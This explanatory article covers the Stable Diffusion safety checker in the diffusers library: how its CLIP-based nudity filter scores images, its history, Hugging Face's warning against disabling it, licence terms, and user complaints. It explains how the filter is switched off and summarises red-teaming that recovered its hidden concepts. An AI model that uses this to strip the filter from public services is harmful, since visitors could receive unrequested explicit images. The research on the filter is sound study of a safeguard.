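# The Diffusers Safety Checker and Hugging Face's Warning Against Disabling It

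## What is the safety checker, where did it come from and how does it decide?

The safety checker is an image classifier that comes with diffusers, an open-source Python library for running image-generation models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes machine-learning models, maintains the library. The checker examines each picture that the image generator Stable Diffusion v1 produces and replaces any it classifies as "not safe for work" (NSFW) with a black square. For this classifier, NSFW means nudity and sexual content. Users can switch the checker off with one argument, and the library then logs a warning in which Hugging Face asks them to keep it on in public services.

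Stable Diffusion v1 is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a typed description called the prompt. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich as the project's leaders. Rombach's research group publishes its code and models under an older name, CompVis. Since August 2022, anyone has been able to download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and run it on a consumer graphics card. Its makers knew it could produce explicit pictures. They had trained it on images from LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web, and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* warns that this collection includes adult material and "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

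A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It needs an encoder for the prompt, a network that removes the noise, and a scheduler that sets the steps. Hugging Face's *Diffusers* page calls a bundle of such components a pipeline, which is meant to let a programmer go from prompt to image in a couple of lines of code. The safety checker is one component of `StableDiffusionPipeline`, the pipeline for Stable Diffusion.

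### CLIP and cosine similarity

The checker builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector made up of many numbers, and image and text embeddings share one space. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives the version as CLIP ViT-L/14 and repeats OpenAI's explanation that the encoders learned from pairs of images and texts, under an objective that rewards high similarity within each pair. After that training, the embedding of a horse photograph is closer to the embedding of the words "a horse" than to that of "a bowl of soup".

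This lets programmers build a classifier without a collection of labelled pictures. They choose a word for what they want to detect, compute its text embedding once, and measure how close each new image's embedding is to it.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*, it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

that is, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice an image and a fitting description of it score well below 1 in CLIP, because the training only has to put the right text ahead of the wrong ones. The checker's thresholds, which lie around 0.2, look low for this reason, but they are not lax in themselves.

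### August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages. On 10 August 2022 it announced that researchers could apply for the weights. The company said more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day with the model. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), a news report of 18 August, put the number of researchers with the code at just over a thousand. It also said the main difference from OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, was that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from producing images of public figures or very toxic content.

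The next day, Friday 19 August, Patrick von Platen (2022) of Hugging Face finished adding the checker to the short reference script that CompVis distributed with the model. The script generated pictures from a prompt and saved them to disk. Von Platen's earlier draft ran the check after the script had saved the pictures, so an explicit image would still have reached the disk. The finished version runs the check first and saves only its output. Esser then merged von Platen's branch, named "add_safety_checker", into the CompVis code.

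The work appears rushed. The merged script swapped the height and width of each checked image before saving it, which would have flipped every image along its diagonal. The public version has the axes in the right order.

The public release followed on 22 August. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, the first outside study of the checker, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) point out that the research stage lasted twelve days and that the checker was added only three days before it ended. They raise this while arguing for staged releases, which are meant to let a small group find a system's limits before everyone has it. Researchers therefore had only three days to test the one safeguard that the public would get.

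*Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) made the final changes for the public version. It replaced the research licence, which had forbidden recipients to distribute harmful or offensive content made with the weights, with the licence that still governs the model. The accompanying instructions describe the checker as a module "to reduce the probability of explicit outputs", and list it beside an invisible watermark that helps viewers recognise machine-made images. Esser also changed the CompVis script to replace blocked pictures with a stock image, `rick.jpeg`, whereas diffusers replaces them with a black square.

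Diffusers added the safety checker in version 0.2.3, the version for Stable Diffusion's public release. Version 0.2.0, which supported the model for researchers with early access, had no such filter.

### Who made it

Accounts of the checker's authorship differ. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announces that "we have developed an AI-based Safety Classifier", listing it among the measures the company took in cooperation with Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams. Hugging Face's *Releases* page attributes the initiative to the model's authors, saying that diffusers will filter images "following the model authors' guidelines and code".

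Von Platen's change to the CompVis script shows where each part of the checker came from. The script imports the checker's code, a class named `StableDiffusionSafetyChecker`, from diffusers and loads the checker's weights from a CompVis model repository. It is therefore true that diffusers inherited the weights from Stable Diffusion, but less true that it inherited the code. CompVis had to add diffusers as a dependency of its own script. Hugging Face's release notes credit the "safety module" in diffusers to patil-suraj, a regular contributor to the library. Their mention of the model authors' "code" may refer to an earlier version that CompVis or Stability AI supplied, in which case the class in diffusers would be an adaptation.

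The script first took the checker's weights from the repository of the research model, version 1.3, which required a login. By the public release, the weights had their own repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), to which a user named valhalla uploaded them on 22 August. The repository had no model card, the standard information sheet for a published model, until 25 November 2022, and the card is mostly blank. The entries for developer, training data, test data and results all read "More information needed". The card doesn't include an error rate or the names of the people who chose the concepts and set the thresholds.

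### From image to decision

Hugging Face's published code for the checker is about eighty lines long and shows most of how the checker works. The pipeline gives the checker the finished images and a copy of them in CLIP's input format, with pixel values scaled to resemble CLIP's training data.

The checker first runs each prepared image through CLIP's image encoder, which produces one embedding of 768 numbers for the whole picture.

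Next, the checker computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three fixed text embeddings, the special care concepts, all of which describe children. Each concept has its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker sets a variable called the adjustment to 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at 0. A match at this stage only makes the test in the next step stricter and does not block the image. An ordinary picture of a child at a birthday party may well produce a match. The adjustment is 0.01 whether the image matches one special care concept or all three.

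The main test compares the image with 17 further text embeddings, the concepts. Hugging Face and CompVis published these only as embeddings, without the words behind them, though Rando and colleagues later worked out that they all concern nudity and sex. For each concept the checker computes

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and rounds the score to three decimal places. If any of the 17 scores is above 0, it flags the image. One match is enough, and 16 very low scores do nothing to offset it.

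Rando and colleagues read the thresholds from the published weights. The thresholds for the 17 concepts range from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of them are exactly 0.19. The thresholds for the special care concepts are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. An adjustment of 0.01 is small in absolute terms, but it is a noticeable tightening when the 17 thresholds span only 0.04.

If an image's similarity to a concept is 0.185 and that concept's threshold is 0.19, the score is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, and the image passes. If the same image also matched a special care concept, the checker would add 0.01, giving 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = +0.005, and block the image. The table shows two more cases, also with invented similarities.

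| Similarity | Threshold | Special care match | Score | Outcome for this concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | 0.19 | no | −0.005 | passes |
| 0.185 | 0.19 | yes | +0.005 | blocked |
| 0.185 | 0.21 | yes | −0.015 | passes |
| 0.1903 | 0.19 | no | 0.000 (rounded from 0.0003) | passes |

The last row follows from the rounding: an image can exceed a threshold by a hair and still get through.

When the checker flags an image, it sets every pixel to zero, which displays as black. It returns the images with a true-or-false flag for each, and diffusers passes these flags to the programmer so that an application can react to them. It also logs a message that it has detected potential NSFW content and advises the user to "try again with a different prompt and/or seed". (The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise.) This message is separate from the warning that appears when somebody disables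 the checker. The function doesn't return the individual scores, so a user who gets a black image can't tell which concept the original matched or how close it was to the threshold.

### Two misleading descriptions

Anyone who wants to rebuild or audit the checker should work from the code, because two prominent descriptions of it contain errors. The step-by-step outline in the appendix to the study by Rando and colleagues appears to reverse the special care step. It sets the adjustment to 0 when an image is close to a special care concept and to 0.01 when it is not. A checker built from those steps would be stricter with pictures that do not show children. The study's main text correctly explains that a special care match makes the filtering more aggressive, so this looks like a slip in the outline and does not affect the findings.

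The official description is also imprecise about what the code computes. Lambert's paragraph on the checker, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, went into the public model's information page on 30 August 2022, according to Hugging Face (2022)'s log of changes. It describes a comparison of "the class probability of harmful concepts" in the embedding space of CLIP's text model. The code computes no probabilities and never runs CLIP's text model. It embeds only the image, because the text embeddings are already stored in the weights. Lambert is more helpful on the thresholds, which he calls "hand-engineered", meaning that someone chose the numbers rather than deriving them by training on labelled images.

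Developers can make the checker stricter by changing its hand-picked numbers. According to a comment in the code, raising the starting value of the adjustment from 0 strengthens the filter but also blocks more harmless images. Stability AI promised that users could readily adjust the parameters, but the original code has no setting for this. The value is written inside the function, so developers have to edit the source or the stored thresholds.

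### Consequences of the design

The checker receives only the finished picture, in two formats, and not the prompt. It therefore passes a harmless picture made from an explicit prompt, and replaces a picture that scores too high with a black square even if the prompt was harmless. The same prompt can be blocked on one attempt and pass on the next, since a new seed produces a different picture with different similarities. This is why the log message includes a suggestion to try another seed.

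A filter on images can catch pictures that a filter on prompts would miss, because users can describe the same scene in many ways and a model trained on adult material may produce nudity that nobody asked for. The two methods can also be used together. Rando and colleagues mention that OpenAI screened the prompts for DALL-E, and suggest that such a filter would make it harder to get round the checker by rewording a prompt.

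The checker runs only after the model has generated the full image, so it can withhold an explicit image but doesn't change the model's ability to make one. Rando and colleagues think that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably be much more effective than any output filter, because it would act on that ability directly.

The checker is also a separate part of the public model's repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, with its own folder and a 1.22-gigabyte weights file. Nearly all of that file is the image half of CLIP. The checker adds 20 embeddings of 768 numbers each and 20 thresholds, or 15,380 numbers in total. The image generator uses none of these numbers and produces the same pictures with or without the checker.

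Because the checker is independent of the model, users can add it to models that come without it. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* one user said it worked when they tested it on a customised version of Stable Diffusion, and another said it was probably not trained for any specific version of the model. This is consistent with the code, which accepts any image. Hugging Face left the checker out when it added a pipeline for SDXL, a later and larger model in the same family, but a reply in the thread *SDXL Safety Checker* shows how to add it manually.

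The checker is just as easy to remove, because whoever runs the model has the generator, the checker and the code that connects them on the same machine, and can disconnect the checker. On a home computer, that is the person typing the prompt. On a website that offers image generation, it is the operator, and visitors have to accept the operator's choice.

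## What does the warning say, and what does it bind users to?

When users disable the checker by adding `safety_checker=None` to the line of code that loads the pipeline, diffusers logs a four-sentence warning. The full text appears in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, which documents a port of diffusers to MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework. The code there belongs to a related pipeline that steers image generation away from a list of unwanted themes, but `StableDiffusionPipeline` logs the same text with its own name filled in.

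### The wording

The warning's first sentence only states that the user has disabled the checker for a particular pipeline. Hugging Face then tells the user to "abide to the conditions of the Stable Diffusion license". The warning doesn't link to the licence or give its exact name, and the licence that applies depends on the model. Stable Diffusion v1 is under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, while the Stable Diffusion 2 repository lists the model's licence as openrail++.

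In the same sentence Hugging Face asks users not to "expose unfiltered results in services or applications open to the public". The request applies to people who run websites, apps and public demos. Someone who generates pictures on a home computer and shows them to nobody already complies with it. The wording also allows other filters, since an operator who replaced the checker with a better classifier would not be exposing unfiltered results. The rule about public services is not one of the licence's conditions, though a quick reader may take it for one because a single "Ensure that" governs both halves of the sentence.

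Hugging Face and the diffusers team "strongly recommend to keep the safety filter enabled in all public facing circumstances", and accept switching it off only for "analyzing network behavior or auditing its results". A researcher measuring how often the model produces unrequested nudity would qualify, because the filter's black squares would hide the images being studied.

This advice is unclear about private use. A hobbyist at home is neither in a public-facing circumstance nor auditing anything. Hugging Face advises the hobbyist to leave the checker on if "only" is read strictly, but a looser reading limits the whole sentence to public services and leaves the hobbyist free to disable it.

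Hugging Face's own practice fits the looser reading. DreamBooth teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs. Its training script first generates ordinary pictures of the same kind of thing, so that the model doesn't forget what other examples look like. According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 0.7.0 stopped using the checker on those pictures. The notes for a later version, copied in *pypi diffusers 0.17.0*, include sample code that passes `safety_checker=None` to demonstrate an add-on for changing a model's style. Neither use involves analysis or auditing, or exposes anything to the public.

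The warning ends with a link for more information to pull request #254, a proposed code change with a discussion attached. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order they are opened, so #254 predates #815, the change that introduced the option. The message doesn't summarise the linked discussion, so users who read only the log don't learn the reasons for Hugging Face's recommendation.

### What triggers the warning

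Diffusers logs the warning if the pipeline has no safety checker and the `requires_safety_checker` setting is on, which it is by default. A single line in the pipeline's constructor, the code that runs once when a program loads the pipeline, checks both conditions.

In the code that MindSpore Lab reproduces, this setting controls only whether the message appears. Its name is misleading, because the setting doesn't make the pipeline require anything. Whether diffusers checks the images depends only on whether a checker is present.

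| Safety checker | `requires_safety_checker` | Warning | Images checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | on | no | yes |
| present | off | no | yes |
| absent | on | yes | no |
| absent | off | no | no |

After logging the warning, the constructor assembles the pipeline as usual. The user doesn't have to confirm anything, and the generator works normally. If a website loads the pipeline once and then serves pictures for a month, the warning is logged only once, where the operator may not read it and visitors never see it.

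The same constructor stops the program with an error, rather than just a warning, if a user supplies a checker but leaves out the feature extractor, the component that converts finished images into CLIP's input format. The error message includes an option for users who don't want the checker, which is to pass `safety_checker=None`, but doesn't mention licences or public services. A programmer who only wants to get rid of the error can therefore learn from the message how to disable the checker.

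Without a checker, the pipeline returns the single value `None` with the images instead of a true-or-false flag for each one. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* explains that `None` means the safety check could not be performed, so it does not show that the images are clean. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a user who had tried to add the checker reported that everything seemed to run fine, but very explicit images kept coming back with `None`. The cause was an old version of diffusers, 0.9.0, and upgrading to 0.13.1 fixed it.

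### When Hugging Face added the option

Hugging Face's release notes list pull request #815, von Platen's "Give more customizable options for safety checker", under version 0.5.0, released in October 2022. The warning mentions `safety_checker=None`, so it is unlikely to be older than that option.

The title of the pull request overstates the change. In a request from the time, copied in Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array*, a developer described the choice as having the checker or not having it at all.

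The option arrived in version 0.5.0, although a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a forum thread for a course by the teaching organisation fast.ai, credits version 0.5.1, "released yesterday". The release notes for 0.5.1 list only a bug fix to the checker's version for Flax, a different machine-learning framework. The two releases came out close together, and the poster had probably just come across the option in the newer one.

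The poster calls the argument "a simpler way" to disable the filter, since anyone who runs diffusers could already do so by editing its code. The poster also passed on a version of Hugging Face's advice that the option is for experimentation and research, not for production services or public demos, where users "might be breaching the license". Whether such uses breach the licence depends on its text.

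### What the licence requires

*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) has the same date as the model's public release. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and the aim stated in the preamble is both open and responsible use of the model. The copyright line names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser "and contributors" but not Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's warning is a reminder of an agreement users have with somebody else.

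The licence forbids particular uses, listed in an attachment, but doesn't require or mention the safety checker. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, harass or defame people, or spread falsehoods to harm others. The list also covers uses unrelated to explicit images, such as giving medical advice. It doesn't include nudity or pornography as such.

People who distribute the model or offer it as an online service must also give recipients of the model a copy of the licence and bind their own users to the same list of forbidden uses. Everyone who generates images is accountable for them and for what happens to them afterwards.

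A public service without the checker could therefore end up in breach, but not simply because the checker is off. Suppose visitors use the service to make sexual pictures of a classmate to humiliate her. They violate the ban on harassment, and probably the one on harming minors. The operator is in breach if it never bound them to the restrictions, or if running the service that way is illegal where it operates. Running the checker would have made the pictures less likely, but it would not have excused anyone if they had got through. An artist who switches the checker off to make nude studies at home violates nothing on the list.

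One clause of the model licence gives only weak support for a duty to keep the checker on. In it, the licensors reserve the right to restrict uses that violate the licence, remotely if necessary, and require users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. But disabling a filter is not a listed violation, and an up-to-date copy of the generator works without the checker. The diffusers library has its own licence, Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows anyone to modify the code, including by deleting the checker.

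The model card is closer to the warning than the licence is. The paragraph that Lambert added in August 2022 states that the "intended use" of Stable Diffusion v1 is with the safety checker. The card also lists misuses, which Boykis (2022) quotes at length in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*. One is "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it", which is nearly the same concern as the one behind Hugging Face's request about public services. The licence's list has no such entry. Ignoring the model card is not a breach of contract, because the card is documentation.

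Only the warning's reminder to obey the licence restates a legal duty, which users have whether the checker is on or off. The request about public services and the recommendation to keep the checker enabled are Hugging Face's advice. Local law may separately require an operator, for example, to keep sexual material away from children, and breaking that law would also break the licence.

### Models that come without the warning

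Each model's repository has a file, `model_index.json`, that lists the components diffusers should load. The file for Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in November 2022, lists no safety checker. With the default setting, anyone who loaded the model normally would have seen a message that they had disabled the safety checker, even though they had not.

On 24 November 2022 von Platen stopped this in three of the new model's repositories. He titled the change to the main one *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (2022), and those to the other two *Disabable safety checker warning* (2022) and *Disable safety checker warning* (2022). He merged all three the same day without descriptions. Each adds two lines and removes one, as appending a setting to this kind of file would, so he most likely turned `requires_safety_checker` off. This removed a false statement, but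 it also removed the advice about public services.

Stability AI could have included the checker, since it works on any image, but changed the training data instead. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reported the change and the reaction to it. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filtering unsafe images out of the training data as the company's general approach for versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone. That excludes Stable Diffusion v1, which Stability AI developed with others. The company calls its filters "robust" but gives no figures for what gets past them.

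Unlike the checker, data filtering can't be switched off with a single argument, but users can reverse its effects by training the model further on their own pictures. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, told users who missed the earlier model's celebrities and artists that they would need to "fine-tune back in" what they wanted; the same method works for nudity.

Stability AI also filters prompts and finished images on its own hosted services. As the operator of those services, it does roughly what Hugging Face's warning recommends to operators.

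The SDXL pipeline also lacks the checker, so there is nothing to disable and no warning. The code in *SDXL Safety Checker* for adding it runs the check after the pipeline has finished. By default, it returns the original images with the flags and discards the blacked-out copies. A developer who pastes it in can detect flagged images but still has to write the code to withhold them.

### The current code

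The checker remained in diffusers after the model's popularity had peaked. In *safety checker*, the researcher tuananhbui89 described the code in diffusers 0.32.0. The copy of the warning in MindSpore Lab's documentation also dates from well after 2022, since the code around it links to the current Stable Diffusion v1.5 repository rather than Runway's older one.

Hugging Face published version 0.43.0 on 12 November 2026. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the checker or the warning in the two releases before that version, and there is no sign that Hugging Face has reworded the message. The checker and its warning are very probably still in the library, although release notes are weaker evidence than the code.

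Hugging Face's introduction to version 0.43.0 still uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 as its first example, so a beginner who copies it starts with a model from the family the checker was built for. But recent releases focus on newer generators such as FLUX.3, Qwen-Image 2.1 and Kandinsky 6, and the release notes don't mention the checker in connection with any of them.

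## Why do users switch the checker off, and how has Hugging Face answered?

Most complaints about the checker come from people who asked for something harmless and got a black square. Frewsh (2022), in *freddy fazbear gets randomly censored?*, reported losing half the pictures of a robot bear from a video game. Boykis wanted pictures of dolphins for a blog post and could only guess why the checker had blocked them.

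In the fast.ai forum thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, the original poster was training the model on photographs of a toy cat. The checker flagged one of the results when the poster changed the prompt from the toy riding a bicycle to the toy flying a plane. Another participant thought the wording was too close to that of adult material, but the checker never receives the prompt, so the wording could only have mattered by changing the image.

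In the Hugging Face thread *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?*, users reported black squares for fractals and for the sun wearing sunglasses. One user posted the checker's internal scores for two pictures that had passed. The highest score was −0.023, so that picture was 0.023 below the nearest threshold. That user wanted diffusers to show these scores and let users make the filter stricter or looser, within a fixed limit that would still block the worst material.

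Users also had trouble judging the filter because they didn't know which concepts it checked for. Lambert wrote in his description of the checker that the concepts were hidden on purpose to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. A commenter quoted this and asked for at least broad hints, so that people could tell whether the filter was hiding too much. A reply passed the question to two other accounts, and the discussion ends there.

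These posts don't show how often the checker is wrong, since people have little reason to start a thread about a picture that passed. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, Krebzonide copied a public demo, switched the checker off in the copy, and found that the blocked pictures were harmless and nearly identical to one that had passed.

### Black images with other causes

Several users reported that the checker blocked even the standard example prompt, a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse. In at least some of these cases, the model had probably failed to produce a proper picture.

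In *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, Ventura reports getting the NSFW message for every prompt, including the astronaut one. One post in the thread calls the filter "too aggressive". A later one mentions a fault in Nvidia's GTX 16-series graphics cards, which produced all-green images unless users switched to full numerical precision. The checker scores those images too, and a plain green one may well exceed a threshold.

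In October 2022 a user named james.em described a similar problem with a 1650 Ti, a card from the same series, in fast.ai's *Lesson 10 official topic*. Switching the checker off removed the NSFW flag, but the images stayed black. Editing the library's code didn't help, nor did raising the number of denoising steps to 42. Pcuenq, one of the developers of diffusers, agreed that the checker didn't look like the cause and suspected a limitation of the card.

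A warning quoted in the thread *Creation of Images from Text-Prompt (Customized Training)* suggests how this happens. The poster had loaded the model without a checker and in 16-bit precision, which saves memory but can't represent numbers above 65,504. A result above this limit becomes infinity, and further arithmetic can turn infinity into "not a number", a marker for an undefined result. The program warned of an "invalid value" when converting the model's output to pixel values, a step that commonly turns undefined values into 0, the value for black.

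The cause is harder to identify in some cases. Kelmeilia, in *Very strict NSFW censor*, also suspected the green-image fault, but had a newer card and reported that switching the checker off "worked". Kelmeilia had asked for 160 by 160 pixel images, far below the 512 by 512 that Stable Diffusion v1 is built for, so the model may have produced a garbled image that the checker wrongly flagged.

Diffusers returns a flag with each image, which helps explain why an image is black. If an image is black and its flag is false, the checker didn't black it out. A true flag is less informative, because the checker can also flag a broken image.

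### Research and training

Researchers may disable the checker because its black squares ruin a dataset. In *RoentGen*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) trained Stable Diffusion to produce chest X-rays from radiology reports. They disabled the checker because it had a high false-positive rate for medical prompts. They then used the synthetic X-rays to help train a program that recognises diseases, and a black square labelled "pneumonia" would have taught that program a false association.

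Hugging Face had the same problem with DreamBooth. In version 0.7.0, it stopped running the checker on the training script's generated pictures, presumably to avoid training the model on pictures of dogs or toys that the checker had blacked out.

Other researchers want to see what the checker hides. The person who opened *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?* pointed out that the documentation lists probing the model's limitations and biases as an acceptable use. They asked how anyone could do that while the software withheld some results.

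*Fake it till you make it* (2022) is a good example of such probing. Its researchers generated pictures for 100 ordinary categories of animals and objects, with the checker off so that they could study the model's unfiltered output. They found nudity in two categories. Prompts for "sarong" produced a few partly nude pictures, and more when the researchers added a dictionary-style description containing the word "body". Prompts for "ski mask" produced nudity when combined with certain backgrounds. Hugging Face's warning allows this kind of auditing, and the results also support keeping the checker on elsewhere, since none of the prompts asked for nudity.

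Researchers can also need a more accurate classifier than an application does, since an overcautious filter can still be useful in an application. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) counted inappropriate images with two other classifiers because the checker produced too many false positives, but still considered it suitable for warning users.

### Users' own machines

Some users think whoever runs the model should decide whether to filter its output. In *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?* one poster praised open source for letting anyone change the code, but was "deliberately cryptic" about how to do it. The poster argued that the model's authors had chosen to include a safety feature, and that people discussing it on the authors' own platform should respect that choice.

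By 17 September 2022, less than four weeks after the public release, someone else had replied to Frewsh with ready-made code for bypassing the checker. Hugging Face did not add an official, easier way to do this until October.

A few users have proposed changes that would remove the safety checker for everybody. In two requests, both titled *Delete safety_checker*, Arunn (2022) proposed deleting it from the repository of Waifu Diffusion, a model derived from Stable Diffusion, and Greattimeloser (2023) proposed deleting it from that of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Greattimeloser closed the request the same day. Neither user left a visible explanation, and they may have thought they were editing private copies.

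There is little disagreement about private use. Krebzonide suggested adding a button to the public demo to disable the checker. The request was refused because tests without the checker had sometimes produced NSFW pictures, but users were told they were free to copy the demo or download the model for themselves. SimianLuo then closed the discussion. The dispute is mostly about public services and how little choice the software gives the people who run them.

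### A flag without a black square

Soon after Hugging Face made the checker optional, a developer made the most detailed proposal for a compromise in a GitHub issue, which Lightrun copied. The developer argued that many applications need an option between replacing flagged images with black squares and running no checker, and gave the example of Reddit, which covers NSFW posts with an overlay that readers have to click through. An application that does something similar needs both the checker's result and the intact picture.

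The developer suggested adding a setting called `black_out_images` to the checker. With the setting off, the checker would still examine every image and return its true-or-false flags, but it would not black out flagged images by setting their pixels to zero. The setting would be on by default, which would preserve the existing behavior.

The issue also outlines an alternative in which the pipeline keeps the original picture and ignores the checker's blacked-out version. This would not have worked as written, because the checker overwrites the original with zeros in the same array that the pipeline passes to it. The pipeline would have had to make a copy first.

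The issue drew 30 comments, 12 of them from maintainers. In one reply, evidently from the Hugging Face account meg-huggingface, the writer agreed completely that the company should write and maintain code for processing generated images, including blurring. The writer said the existing approach came out of discussions with Stability AI and "definitely wasn't one I had recommended". Hugging Face had too few engineers free to do the more nuanced work, and a job description for it had not yet been approved. The writer welcomed help from the community but said that Stability AI should agree to any change.

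The next commenter asked why Stability AI should have any say, since it didn't appear to maintain the original code and its staff hadn't written the paper on the model. One possible answer is that Stability AI claimed the classifier as its own work in its launch announcement.

Hugging Face therefore accepted the criticism, but it doesn't seem to have added the proposed `black_out_images` setting to the checker. The code in the later thread *SDXL Safety Checker* has to discard the blacked-out copies itself, which would be unnecessary if the setting existed. The library came close to the proposal in a different pipeline, Safe Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents a separate output field for the pictures that the checker flagged.

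Developers have found alternatives to the black square. One participant in *Lesson 10 official topic* built a server that returned a picture of a happy teddy bear instead. Stability AI blurs some flagged pictures on its hosted service and blocks others, and admits that its filter makes mistakes. The developer m1guelpf, who thought black squares served website visitors badly, recommended steering the model away from inappropriate content while it generates the picture.

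### Hugging Face's advice and its ethical guidelines

Hugging Face has never kept the option secret. A participant in *Lesson 10 official topic* credits pcuenq with a way to switch the checker off, and the result described there matches the one-argument method in *Lesson 9 official topic*. The Lesson 9 post, which advises against public use, may therefore also be pcuenq's. The release notes *v0.17.0 Improved LoRA, Kandinsky 2.1, Torch Compile Speed-up & More* include no such advice with their sample code, which loads a model without the checker to draw a girl at dusk and lists "large breasts" among the features to avoid.

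In March 2023, about five months after adding the option, Hugging Face published its *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library*. The guidelines are meant to inform maintainers' technical decisions, and they commit the project to "anticipating and mitigating" the technology's risks. The announcement lists Safe Stable Diffusion and the staged release of sensitive models under the heading "Encouraging safety in deployment". It also mentions a "Not For All Eyes" tag that authors can add to their repositories. The tag labels material without removing it, much as the GitHub issue had proposed for images.

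Hugging Face's *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines*, in the library's documentation, lists "sexual content generation in inappropriate contexts" as one of the risks. This wording identifies the context as the problem rather than the sexual content itself, which fits the company's position on the checker. A nude picture calls for different treatment on a hobbyist's screen than on a children's website, and only the person who deploys the model knows which case applies.

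In the guidelines, Hugging Face also promises to explain technical choices to users and to keep the library simple and accessible to people without technical expertise. An easy off switch supports accessibility. Hiding the checker's concepts fits poorly with the promise to explain technical choices, although Hugging Face adopted the guidelines after the checker was in use.

### Whom a removable default can influence

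A default mainly influences people who have no firm plan. A developer who builds a website from the library's example code gets the checker without doing anything. If the developer removes it, the warning is a reminder that visitors might see pictures they didn't ask for. The sarong and ski-mask results show that this can happen.

Some developers want this protection. In May 2024, rickstaa (2024) turned the checker on by default in software for running image-generation models, so that users would be notified about NSFW images. There is no evidence that Hugging Face's warning prompted the change, but the warning is meant to encourage such decisions.

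Neither the default nor the warning can stop somebody who is determined to misuse the model, because that person controls the code. Removing the option to disable the checker would achieve little, since the bypass from September 2022 worked without it. That bypass also showed no warning, whereas people who use the official option at least see Hugging Face's request to keep the checker on. The option does make disabling the checker easier, because a single argument is easier to copy than a change to the code. One poster in *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?* was trying to edit a compiled file, which most people can't read, and would have found the argument much easier.

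The all-or-nothing choice is a more serious weakness because it works against the developers whom Hugging Face can influence. If the checker blocks too many harmless pictures on a public site, the operator can either put up with the complaints or remove the checker. Running time may also matter. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* the owner of a startup that generates many images asked how much time the checker would add, and couldn't afford to experiment. An operator who wants to let users click through to a flagged picture can load the pipeline without the checker and run the checker separately, but diffusers then logs the warning by default, even though the site still checks every picture.

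### Replicate's website and API

Replicate is a company that runs models for customers on its own servers. According to its *Safety checking*, it enables its safety checker for pictures that people generate on its website with SDXL, Flux (another family of image models), or customised versions of either. Customers who use the API, the interface through which other programs send requests, can disable the checker. The input form for one of Replicate's models shows that the checker is on by default for API requests too.

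Replicate says its checker also covers violence, so it may not be the same classifier as the one in diffusers. But its reasons for letting customers disable the checker are similar to the complaints about Hugging Face's. The company concedes that the checker can be too restrictive and flag safe content, and says API customers may prefer their own safety model or a third party's.

This is close to Hugging Face's distinction between public services and other uses, but Replicate can enforce the website part because the software runs on its own machines. It can't tell from an API request whether the customer has a better filter or just wants explicit pictures. Replicate refers API customers to its terms of service for the rules on what they may do.

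## What does the checker miss, and what does it wrongly block?

The checker checks only for nudity and sex, so it lets through violence, gore and most other disturbing material. It also blocks some harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues documented both problems in October 2022, less than two months after the public release. Other researchers have since tested the checker on larger sets of images.

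### How researchers identified the hidden concepts

Nobody can read the original words from an embedding, but anyone can run CLIP's text encoder on a guess and see whether the result matches. Rando and colleagues compare this to recovering a weak password from its hash, a scrambled form that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The method works when there are few likely words to try, and knowing the filter's purpose narrowed them considerably.

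The researchers' word list combined the 10,000 most common English words, two lists of offensive words, names of body parts, and the names of Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users. If a word's embedding had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored embedding, that word was the blocked concept. Some concepts were phrases, which the researchers guessed from the closest single words. Running the encoder on the list took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent. Because the checker had no model card yet, they also had to search unfinished code changes to find out which version of CLIP it used.

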